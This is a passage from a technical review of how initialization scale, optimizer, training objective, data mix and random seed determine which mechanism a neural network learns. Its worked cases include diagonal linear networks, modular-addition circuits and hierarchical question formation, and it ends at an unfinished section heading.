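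- On 16 datasets of tables, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. Designed activations closed the gap, and a separate curve for each column sometimes put the networks ahead. The best level of complexity varied from one dataset to another.
- On images with more than one usable feature, different designed activations steered networks toward different features.

The first two results used the same images and changed only the form of the answer. Comparing them shows that how the designer encodes the output can affect whether a preference for simple functions suits a task.

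Researchers have also had difficulty measuring simplicity in large models. The 2025 study used total variation, which measures how much a network's output moves up and down along a straight line between two examples. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) applied a version of it to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They smoothed the model's ReLU units in four steps, which should strengthen its preference for simple functions. In one version of CLIP, total variation stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 throughout, while their own measure, which divides the model's sensitivity to coarse features of an image by its sensitivity to fine ones, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. They point out that total variation cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. In a larger version of CLIP, however, their own measure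 fell at one of the four steps before rising again.

Chang and colleagues also found that models with a stronger bias toward simplicity did better on unfamiliar kinds of images, while more complex models did better on images altered to fool them. So no single strength of the bias is best, even within image classification.

### From seven bits to large networks

According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee called the Boolean experiment's seven input bits and 10-layer network of width 40 "extremely unrealistic" and opposed publication to the end. The team replied that physicists learned a great deal about magnets from the Ising model, which leaves out nearly all the detail of real ones. They also said their network can compute all 2^128 functions and easily overfit, so the puzzle of why networks usually don't overfit applies fully to it. They added a test with 128 input bits,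 which gave similar results. Two other referees recommended publication.

The reply is convincing on the team's original question of why networks with so many weights generalize at all. Their results on images also support it. In tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs, errors on new images rose with weight scale and depth. Ard Louis, the senior member of the team, writes in the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor* that the findings are too broad to fully explain why some architectures beat others on particular data. Explaining why a network learns one of two mechanisms that both fit the data requires at least as much detail.

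In a transformer, attention raises complexity by multiplying signals together, while residual connections, layer normalization and GELU units lower it. Teney and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The sequences were fairly compressible with GPT-2's standard GELU units, more so with ReLU, and less so with tanh or sine. Layer normalization makes the raw size of many weights unimportant, but it has its own scaling factor, and changing that factor changed the complexity of the sequences. A sensitivity analysis of a transformer that varies only the weight scale could therefore miss the effect of this factor.

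With 10^8 draws, counting will probably miss a function whose probability is well below 10^−8, and any specific mechanism in a large network is likely to be far rarer than that. The method can therefore show which kinds of function an architecture favors, but not how likely "move right" is relative to "reach the coin".

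## Checking whether initialization and optimizer change the result

The function prior leaves out training. The size of the starting weights and the update rule can each affect which mechanism gradient descent reaches. We can work out the effect of the starting weights exactly for one very small network.

### One data point and two ways to fit it

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyze the diagonal linear network. This network computes β1x1 + β2x2 + …, like linear regression, but stores each coefficient as a difference of two squared weights, βi = ui² − vi². Every weight starts at the same value α, the initialization scale, so every coefficient starts at zero. Training is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

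Suppose there is one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 2. Any coefficients with β1 + 2β2 = 2 fit it perfectly. One such pair is (0, 1), which gives the first input no weight. Another is (0.4, 0.8), which has the smallest sum of squares. For the inputs (1, 0), the first pair predicts 0 and the second predicts 0.4.

The slope of the squared error with respect to each weight is proportional to that weight, so the weights grow or shrink exponentially. The second input is twice as large as the first, which makes its exponent twice as large too. If S measures how far training has gone, then

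β1 = α²(e^S − e^(−S)) and β2 = α²(e^(2S) − e^(−2S))

S rises from zero until β1 + 2β2 reaches 2. Dividing the two formulas gives β2/β1 = e^S + e^(−S). When α is large, a value of S near zero is enough to fit the example, so the ratio is close to 2 and the coefficients are close to (0.4, 0.8). When α is small, S has to become large before the network fits the example, which makes β2 much larger than β1.

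| Initialization scale α | Final β1 | Final β2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

All four networks have the same architecture, data and update rule, and all four fit perfectly.

Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that whenever training reaches a perfect fit, a very large α leads to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. With a very small α, training instead minimizes the sum of absolute values, which usually sets many coefficients to zero. If only 5 of 1,000 inputs matter, the small-α fit needs on the order of 35 examples (5 × ln 1,000) to predict well, while the large-α fit needs on the order of 1,000.

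The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter, but only when α is not small. If the weights for the first input start out twice as large as those for the second, the large-α fit changes from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5), so the first input now has the larger coefficient. The small-α fit is still (0, 1).

How small α has to be depends on the data and the depth of the network. With inputs of (1, 1.1) and a target of 1.1, the sparsest fit with the smallest coefficient is still (0, 1), but the two coefficients now grow at nearly the same rate, and β1 falls to 0.01 only when α is about 10^−11. If each coefficient is a difference of two cubes instead of two squares, which corresponds to a three-layer network, an α of 0.024 is enough. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the two-layer network can require an exponentially small α, while deeper networks approach the sparse fit at much larger values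 of α.

Width has the opposite effect. In a related model that multiplies two matrices, the result depends on the size of the initial output times the square root of the width. Making the model 100 times wider without changing its initial output raises this product tenfold and moves the result toward the large-α fit. In experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initializations were at the edge between the two regimes, where a modest change of scale could easily change the result.

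Gradient descent finds the perfect fit nearest to its starting weights when the initialization scale α is very large or very small, but Woodworth and colleagues show that it finds a different perfect fit at intermediate values.

### A transformer that follows the rule or copies the exception

The initialization scale can determine which of two mechanisms a transformer learns, and these two are much easier to tell apart. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences containing a number x, two symbols and some irrelevant numbers. Each symbol stood for an operation: 1 meant "add 5", 2 meant "add 1", 3 meant "subtract 2" and 4 meant "subtract 8". The network had to apply both operations in turn, so the symbols 1 and 2 gave x + 6.

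There are 16 ordered pairs of symbols, and 14 of them followed this rule in training. The researchers gave the pair (3, 4) the answer x − 6 instead of the correct x − 10, and left out (4, 3). After training, they tested the network on (4, 3). It should answer x − 10 if it has learned the separate operations, or copy the exception and answer x − 6 if it treats (4, 3) as the same pair as (3, 4).

Both answers are reasonable. Additions and subtractions can be applied in either order with the same result, so the training data is consistent with ignoring the order. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the first mechanism needs four operations and the second needs ten rules, one for each unordered pair. But the first mechanism also has to store (3, 4) as an exception, while the second fits all 15 trained pairs without exceptions.

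Each layer's starting weights had a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. For a layer with 400 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.015. Small starting weights led the model to output x − 10 and larger ones led it to output x − 6, in each case with high accuracy over a range of scales. In the deeper models, the largest scales gave poor results even on the trained pairs, so a scale that makes a shallow transformer copy the exception may prevent a deep one from learning the task.

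The researchers also examined how each layer combined the inputs. In networks that copied the exception, the first layer combined the two symbols, and the second layer combined the result with the number. In networks that answered x − 10, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately, and the second layer merged the results. These internal differences are better evidence of a difference in mechanism than the answers alone.

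The results show what each scale can produce under favorable conditions, but not how often it does. For each of three random seeds, the team tried nine learning rates (step sizes) and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers, then averaged over the seeds. Within limits, a higher learning rate and stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, also made x − 10 more likely.

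Repeating the experiment with the larger GPT-2 architecture gave the same trend, over a narrower range of scales. The team also compared small starting weights and strong weight decay with large starting weights and weak weight decay on COGS, a language test that includes new combinations of familiar words and structures. With 20,000 training examples, both versions scored over 99% on familiar kinds of sentences, but the version with small starting weights and strong decay did significantly better on unfamiliar ones. Because the versions differed in both settings, we can't tell how much of the gap came from initialization.

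### How long the starting weights matter

How much initialization affects the final network depends on the rest of the training recipe, according to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026). Practitioners often assume that it has little effect and regard it as a way to make training stable. Das and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten random seeds per setting, and measured the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy, which they call initialization memory.

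With plain SGD at a low learning rate, accuracy on new images was 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest, although every network classified at least 99.5% of its training images correctly. The table shows how this gap changed with the training recipe. All runs used batches of 128 images. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training recipe | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
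|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on squared weights | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Standard tuned SGD recipe | 0.0 |

The tuned recipe uses a learning rate of 0.1, momentum (which carries over part of each previous step), weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images. It gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%. Smaller batches helped most recipes somewhat. With batches of 16, the gap was 22.8 points for low-rate SGD and 1.6 for Adam.

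Training longer at the low rate made almost no difference, and Das and colleagues explain why using a network with two weights in sequence. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, with loss (abx − y)². When the steps are infinitely small, a² and b² change by the same amount, so a² − b² stays constant. If x and y are both 1, training from a = b = 0.1 ends at a = b = 1, while training from a = 3 and b = 0.1 ends at about a = 3.02 and b = 0.33. Both networks compute the same function, but the second keeps its initial imbalance however long it trains.

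Real training takes finite steps. If a step changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, where η is the learning rate and g depends on the current error, then a² − b² shrinks by a factor of 1 − η²g². At a learning rate of 0.001, it shrinks very little. Near a perfect fit, g is close to zero except for noise from random batches, which is weaker when the batches are larger. A penalty on squared weights shrinks both weights by an amount proportional to η instead of η². Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so a² and b² no longer change by nearly equal amounts, and their difference also changes in proportion to η.

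Das and colleagues therefore measure training time in three ways, depending on what removes the imbalance:

- For plain SGD, they add up η² over all steps and divide by the batch size.
- For SGD with a penalty of strength λ, they add up λη.
- For Adam and similar methods, they add up η.

On the first measure, low-rate SGD with batches of 128 reaches a total of 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, the total reaches 4.7 after 300 epochs, and the gap falls to 9.7 points. The low-rate setup would need almost two million epochs to reach a total of 4.7. With the penalty, a total of 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, and a total of 4.7 left a gap of less than 1 point.

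The measures work well for comparing recipes of the same kind, but they don't share a scale: a value of 4.7 came with a gap of 9.7 points in one case and less than 1 point in the other. Das and colleagues derived the measures for much simpler networks than ResNet-9, so they describe them as a way to organize the results.

Another effect probably contributes to the gap. ResNet-9 uses batch normalization, which rescales each unit's signals, so multiplying the weights that feed into a unit by a constant doesn't change the unit's output. The initialization scale therefore hardly affects the function prior. But making these weights c times larger makes the loss gradient c times smaller, so the relative change in the weights per step of plain SGD is c² times smaller, as if the learning rate were lower. At scale 2.5, this relative change is 625 times smaller than at scale 0.1 with the same learning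 rate.

Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from training, not from the untrained network. Their results support this for accuracy on ordinary test images, but they didn't test whether the networks used the same mechanism. Zhang and colleagues trained their transformers with Adam and weight decay, both of which reduced the test accuracy gap in ResNet-9, and the starting scale still determined how the network handled the pair (4, 3). Although the experiments differ in many other ways, a gap of zero in ordinary test accuracy is weak evidence that initialization has no effect on the mechanism.

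### Does training sample from the posterior?

If training amounted to drawing a network from the Bayesian posterior, researchers could work out which mechanism the network is likely to learn from the prior and the data, without considering the optimizer. One argument that training does work this way relies on the noise in SGD. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) points out that SGD with a constant learning rate first approaches a minimum and then keeps moving around it. The distribution of the weights becomes stable, and with the right settings it approximates the posterior.

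*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which SGD would match the posterior more closely. If the noise had the same strength in every direction and stayed constant during training, SGD would follow the same equation as particles in a warm fluid. At the right temperature, its long-run distribution would be the posterior, and the chance of finding the weights near a given minimum would be proportional to that minimum's marginal likelihood.

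A process that has reached its long-run distribution no longer depends on where it started, so the gap of about 26 points after 5,000 epochs shows that SGD with a low learning rate had not reached that distribution. The 2017 argument is more plausible for training with high learning rates or Adam. But even if the starting weights no longer affect the result, the final distribution isn't necessarily the posterior. It could be another distribution that depends on the optimizer.

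Mingard and colleagues' claim is about many training runs from different random starts, so it can hold even if the result of each run depends on its starting weights. In their digit experiment, training also produced 913 of the functions they drew from the posterior. These functions accounted for 99.96% of the posterior draws and 97.70% of the training runs. The average error on new digits was 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD. They found similar agreement for clothing images, movie reviews and radar data, and for Adam and three other optimizers.

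The neural tangent kernel, a theory that describes gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps, missed functions that about a third of the SGD runs learned. So for this network, the posterior predicted the results of SGD better than this theory did, even though the theory was built to describe gradient descent.

Mingard and colleagues expected the optimizer and its settings to make smaller differences. In their later work on Boolean functions, they add that SGD may have useful biases of its own. They used standard initializations in the digit experiment, so the close agreement there doesn't show what would happen at other initialization scales.

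In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) varied the initialization scale of LeNet, a small image network, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. For each initialization, they collected 2,000 networks trained by SGD and 2,000 found by drawing random weights until a network classified all 16 images correctly. Chiang and colleagues had used this guessing method in an earlier study and concluded that the architecture explains most of generalization and SGD plays a secondary role.

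When Peleg and Hein drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as that study had done, average accuracy on new digits was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With a standard initialization, which adjusts the scale of the weights to the size of each layer, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Guessing's stayed about the same, because the scale of each layer's weights doesn't affect how this ReLU network classifies an image.

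The large starting weights had made SGD stop too early. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradient is then nearly zero too, and training ends with the boundary between the two digits still very close to some of the images. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from those images.

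Changing the scale of each layer at initialization left the prior over classifications the same but raised SGD's accuracy by nearly 13 points. A prediction based only on that prior would be the same for both initializations, so this result is the clearest evidence that a prior alone can't predict what training finds.

Peleg and Hein also used the two methods to separate the effects of width and depth. Wider networks did better under SGD but not under guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Deeper networks did worse under both, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove a related result for matrix factorization, where a model fills in a matrix as a product of smaller ones. They show that guessing generalizes worse as the model gets wider,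 and that it then does worse than gradient descent. But greater depth improves guessing in their model, whereas it made guessing worse in Peleg and Hein's image networks, so the effect of depth differed between the two kinds of model.

The amount of data accounts for part of the disagreement. Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training images, because guessing quickly takes too much computation, while Mingard and colleagues used 10,000. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. But if two mechanisms agree on all images of the same kind, adding more of those images can't rule out either mechanism.

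Researchers could also measure how much of weight space each mechanism occupies, but they would have to include every region where that mechanism occurs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that volume could explain generalization even if each minimum that generalizes well is small, as long as there are enough of them. So comparing the volume around one "move right" network with the volume around one "reach the coin" network wouldn't show which mechanism has more volume in total, let alone which one training favors.

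### The open problem of opposing staircases

Singular learning theory has the same gap between Bayesian and gradient-based learning. Its theorems about the learning coefficient apply to the posterior and do not cover gradient descent. Levine proposes an open problem, "Opposing staircases", as a first step toward connecting the two kinds of learning.

Deep linear networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found an exact solution for how these networks learn, which separates what the network has to learn into independent components, each with a strength s. If a is the amount of a component that a two-layer network has learned so far, then a grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a). It stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Stronger components rise first.

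Smaller starting weights lengthen the time between learning one component and learning the next. Suppose a component of size a and strength s grows at the rate 2a(s − a), and two components have strengths 2 and 1. If both start at a = 0.001, they reach half their final size at times 1.9 and 3.5. If both start at one millionth, the times are 3.6 and 6.9. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for long stretches, with sudden drops between them. Each flat stretch lies near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill. If training stops between the two drops, the network has learned the stronger component and almost nothing of the weaker one.

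Levine asks whether the learning coefficient rises in steps that match the steps in which the loss falls. If it does, gradient descent moves from simple solutions to more complex ones, in the same sense of "simple" that determines what the posterior favors. The first obstacle is that the usual definition of the learning coefficient fails at saddle points. At a minimum of the loss, the coefficient describes how fast the volume of nearby weights shrinks as we lower the limit on how far their loss can exceed the minimum. At a saddle point, the nearby weights with lower loss always fall within this limit, so the volume doesn't shrink to zero. One possible replacement counts only the weights whose loss is within a small distance of the saddle's loss, above or below.

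There is some reason to expect a connection, since Khan and Rue, whom Levine cites, derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. But a proof for deep linear networks would not cover the nonlinear networks that people use in practice. Levine suggests starting with a simulation, because the usual method of estimating the learning coefficient can run at any setting of the weights, including a saddle point.

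## Checking whether architecture, data and random seed change the mechanism

For most tasks, researchers have to guess a network's mechanism from its answers. They have looked more closely at two small tasks, modular addition (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock) and turning statements into questions. For both, they have also varied the architecture, the training data and the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

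### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, a network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. With p = 59 there are only 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Researchers train a network on some of these pairs and test it on the rest.

The network can memorize the training sums, which doesn't help with the others, or learn a Fourier solution, which represents numbers as waves and works for every sum. Networks often memorize first and generalize to the remaining sums only much later, which researchers call grokking. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarizes the results of Nanda and colleagues, who divided grokking into three phases: memorization, formation of the Fourier circuit, and a cleanup that removes what the network had memorized.

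In a Fourier solution, each number a becomes a point on a circle at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways to get from two such points to the answer:

- The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). Each candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct one.
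- The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points. The distance of the midpoint from the center depends on a − b, so the score becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza algorithm uses absolute values instead of products, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. It works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network can't distinguish the two sums. Using several circles with different frequencies solves this. With p = 59 and frequency k = 1, the signal for two numbers that are 29 apart is scaled by a factor of only 0.03, but with k = 2 the factor is almost 1.

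Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant. Attention determines how much each position in the input draws on the others. They measured how far the score of the correct answer depended on a − b, on a scale from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for none. The value was 0.85 for the standard transformer and 0.17 for the one with constant attention. In the constant-attention transformer, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

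They then trained many networks that mixed constant and standard attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention learned Pizza, those with mostly standard attention learned Clock, and the change between them was sharp. Wider networks needed a larger share of standard attention to learn Clock. The team attributes this to extra width strengthening the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

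These results cover only networks that arranged the numbers in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that answered every test sum correctly arranged them this way, as did between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers. Most of the others used arrangements that the team did not analyze in detail.

### How finely to distinguish mechanisms

Two later studies argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined the first hidden layer after attention, including in two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. The input to each unit there is approximately

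cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ are constants that the unit has learned. If the two phases are equal, the expression becomes 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ₁), which contains the factor that was supposed to identify Pizza. All units of the same frequency then depend on just two quantities, the coordinates of the midpoint. If the phases are unrelated, the units depend on four quantities, and the inputs form a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc.

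Two quantities accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the Clock network, in the Pizza network, and in a simple network that adds the vectors for the two numbers before its first hidden layer. A network that places the two vectors side by side needed four. This makes sense, because only adding the vectors forces each unit to treat both numbers alike. The pattern held across hundreds of trained networks. It shows that the Clock and Pizza networks start from nearly the same representation, even though their final scores differ, as Zhong and colleagues measured.

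*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives an even broader description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any number below 91. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave only one.

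According to their theorem, six random frequencies are enough for p = 59 to make the correct answer score higher than every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score, with 95% probability. Nine are enough when p is a hundred times larger. In practice, the number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. A network with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for its inputs uses all 29 frequencies that exist for p = 59. Adding a layer or learned input vectors reduces the number to a few.

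Whether a change in architecture or seed changes the mechanism therefore depends on how finely we distinguish mechanisms:

| Distinction | What changes it | Can it change an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized sums or Fourier solution | length of training, among other things | yes |
| Clock or Pizza, judged by the final scores | attention and width | no |
| Disc or torus in the first layer | how the network combines its inputs | no |
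| Number of frequencies | depth and learned input vectors | no |
| Which frequencies | random seed | no |

The last four rows assume a fully trained network that answers all 3,481 sums correctly. No other inputs exist, so these distinctions can't affect its answers, but they can matter if someone alters the network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles in each network, the Clock network still answered every sum correctly, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

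For a claim about behavior, such as whether an agent will run past a coin, the only distinctions that matter are those that can change what the agent does. Someone who wants to repair or monitor a network by reading its weights needs finer distinctions, and has less reason to expect them to carry over from one network to the next. Even predicting which frequencies a network will learn is an open problem, according to Levine.

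### Grokking and the learning coefficient

The distinction between memorizing and generalizing is the one that affects a network's answers, and singular learning theory offers an explanation of how networks move from the first to the second. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking as a competition between regions of weight space that fit the training sums about equally well. In this account, the memorizing region has the larger learning coefficient λ, so the posterior favors the generalizing region. The theory doesn't predict when gradient descent will move from one region to the other.

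They derived formulas for λ in a network with K hidden units that square their inputs. λ is at most pK/2 for a memorizing solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalizing solution. In their main experiment, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing solution's λ is at most 27,136 and the generalizing solution's is 80,896. The formulas therefore give the memorizing solution the lower λ, which is the wrong order. One reason is that the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output weights.

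Cullen and colleagues note that λ would be smaller if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct units. λ would fall below 27,136 only if the network used at most 343 of its 1,024 units. But they found that the final λ grows in proportion to the width, and they take this as evidence that a wide network is more than a small solution with redundant units added.

The evidence for their account therefore comes from measurements. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy hardly changed and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. The estimate followed generalization closely, which is impressive because it used only the training data. A standard measure of the loss's curvature also rose and fell with grokking, but it later rose again while λ kept falling.

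λ has been less useful for predicting individual runs. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on 40% of the sums for p = 53, and only 168 of them grokked. Among those, the change in free energy was related to the waiting time in the predicted direction, but only weakly. In a second kind of network, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

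Lakkapragada also mentions a different task, fitting a sine wave, where a wide ReLU network that memorized had a smaller λ than a model that generalized. This doesn't contradict Cullen and colleagues' measurements, because the two models had different architectures, but it shows that a smaller λ is not a reliable sign of generalization when the architecture also changes.

Even if the generalizing region always had the smaller λ, it might contain solutions other than the Fourier one. Levine poses an open problem about this for networks with squaring units that fit all p² sums exactly. The problem is whether, near a Fourier solution, every exact fit with the smallest λ must use a single frequency in each unit that contributes to the output. The first case to settle is p = 5 with nine hidden units. A counterexample would show that a mechanism can be as simple as possible, as measured by λ, without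 having the structure researchers know how to read from the weights.

### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. A hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, while a linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules move "does" in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", but they differ for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

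If researchers train a network only on questions for which the hierarchical and linear rules give the same result, its accuracy on questions for which they give different results shows which rule it learned. A network gets 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tested whether the result depends on the training objective, meaning which predictions count toward the loss. They trained small transformers on this task and four similar ones, with up to five objectives and five seeds each. One objective, language modeling, trained the network to predict every word of both the statement and the question. The others trained it to predict only the question, part of the question, or just the verb.

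Nearly all the networks were close to perfect on familiar kinds of sentences, but only language modeling gave good results on the new kind in all five tasks. For English questions, its average was 76%. Networks trained with the other objectives averaged at most 60%, even when the team varied their depth, width and number of attention heads. Recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads one word at a time, also learned the hierarchical rule with language modeling but not when the loss counted only the output.

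Some earlier studies concluded that transformers tend to learn linear rules. Ahuja and colleagues point out that those studies used an objective that counts only the output, so the tendency probably came from the objective rather than the architecture. They suggest that the linear rule is simpler for choosing one verb, while the hierarchical rule is simpler for predicting whole sentences. Anyone arguing from simplicity therefore has to consider everything the network is trained to predict.

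A network can also contain both mechanisms. The team took a partly trained network that got 30% of the new questions right and searched for attention heads to remove. Removing one set left a network that followed the hierarchical rule and got 100%, while removing another left one that followed the linear rule and got 0%. The search used some of the new questions, but it failed on networks with random weights, so it probably found something training had produced. Both parts remained for most of training, even as the whole network moved toward the hierarchical rule. When the team added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a linear part.

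### How the grammar comparison depends on its prior

Ahuja and colleagues also asked which rule an ideal Bayesian learner would prefer. They used a simpler task, subject-verb agreement, and wrote four grammars for it. In the hierarchical grammar, the verb agrees with its subject, and in the linear grammar, it agrees with the nearest noun. The third grammar only lists the sentence types in the data, where a sentence type is a sequence of word classes, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The fourth has a single state and lets any kind of word follow any other.

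Their prior gives less probability to grammars with more symbols and more rules. On a dataset of 120 sentence types that both main grammars can produce, the natural logarithms of the probabilities were:

| Grammar | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior (up to a constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| List of sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 |
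| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |

The hierarchical grammar won, and transformers trained on this data did generalize hierarchically. On a smaller dataset of 12 sentence types, the one-state grammar won, and the transformers favored neither rule. The team takes these results as evidence that transformers learn the simplest grammar that fits well.

The likelihood favors the linear grammar over the hierarchical one by 23 nats. The hierarchical grammar has the higher posterior only because the prior favors it by 252 nats. Ahuja and colleagues therefore tested how sensitive the result is to the prior by varying the parameter that sets the penalty for extra symbols and rules. The hierarchical grammar had the higher posterior in all 49 combinations they tried.

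That test could not have come out otherwise, because the hierarchical grammar has 25 symbols and 38 rules while the linear one has 41 and 63, so a penalty on these numbers favors the hierarchical grammar at any setting. By the team's formula, this penalty accounts for only about 28 of the 252 nats between the two grammars' log priors at the setting they used. The rest comes from the cost of specifying each rule's content and probability, which the team did not vary. The whole difference in log prior would still have to shrink to about 9% of its size (23/252) before the linear grammar could win.

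The result is much more sensitive to how we count the data. Ahuja and colleagues counted each sentence type once, but they trained the transformers on 50,000 sentences, or roughly 400 for each of the 120 types. Counting every type r times multiplies the log likelihoods by r and leaves the priors unchanged. The hierarchical grammar has the highest posterior probability only until r reaches about 11. The linear grammar has the highest between about 11 and 94, and the list of sentence types has the highest above that. On the smaller dataset, counting each type twice is enough to make the hierarchical grammar more probable than the one-state grammar.

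Counting each type once can be reasonable when asking which sentence structures a language allows. But an ideal learner that counted every training sentence would memorize the list, which the transformers did not do. The agreement between the Bayesian comparison and the trained networks therefore depends on counting types, and the evidence for it comes mainly from two datasets.

### Data mixes and random seeds

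Training examples can change which rule a network learns even when they don't directly favor either rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers with language modeling on the same question task, with 50 seeds per dataset. The networks had to copy statements as well as form questions, and copying gives no evidence about which verb to move.

The researchers varied only the statements. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the example of the unicorn who doesn't sing, and others had it at the end. When no statements had a clause between subject and verb, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements had one there, the networks strongly favored the hierarchical rule. Every network answered familiar questions perfectly.

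Qin and colleagues explain that when a clause separates a verb from its subject, tracking the sentence's structure helps a network predict the next word. The network can then use the same mechanism to form questions. An analyst who looked only at the questions would find a Bayes factor of 1 between the rules and miss what determined which rule the network learned.

Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome depend on the seed. In some runs, accuracy on the new questions settled at either 100% or 0%, and both outcomes occurred when 10% of the statements had the clause at the end. In other runs, accuracy on the new questions kept fluctuating, although the training loss and the accuracy on familiar questions were steady. The rule these networks appear to have learned therefore depends on when training stops.

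The variety of the sentences mattered too. The researchers kept the number of statements at 50,000, all with a clause in the middle, and varied how many different sentence structures they contained:

| Different structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable; applies the hierarchical rule only to structures seen in training |
| 5 to 20 | unstable |
| 50 or more | stable; applies the hierarchical rule generally |

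They found the same three stages with data that favored the linear rule, except that the most varied data led to the linear rule.

An average over seeds can hide this kind of split. Ahuja and colleagues' 76% was an average of five networks, some of which scored 100%, so it doesn't describe a typical network. Five seeds are also too few to rule out a second outcome. Even if all five networks learn the same rule, the other rule could still appear in up to 45% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. If all 50 networks learn the same rule, as in the test without clauses in the middle, that limit falls to about 6%.

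## Fitting a simplicity penalty to trained transformers

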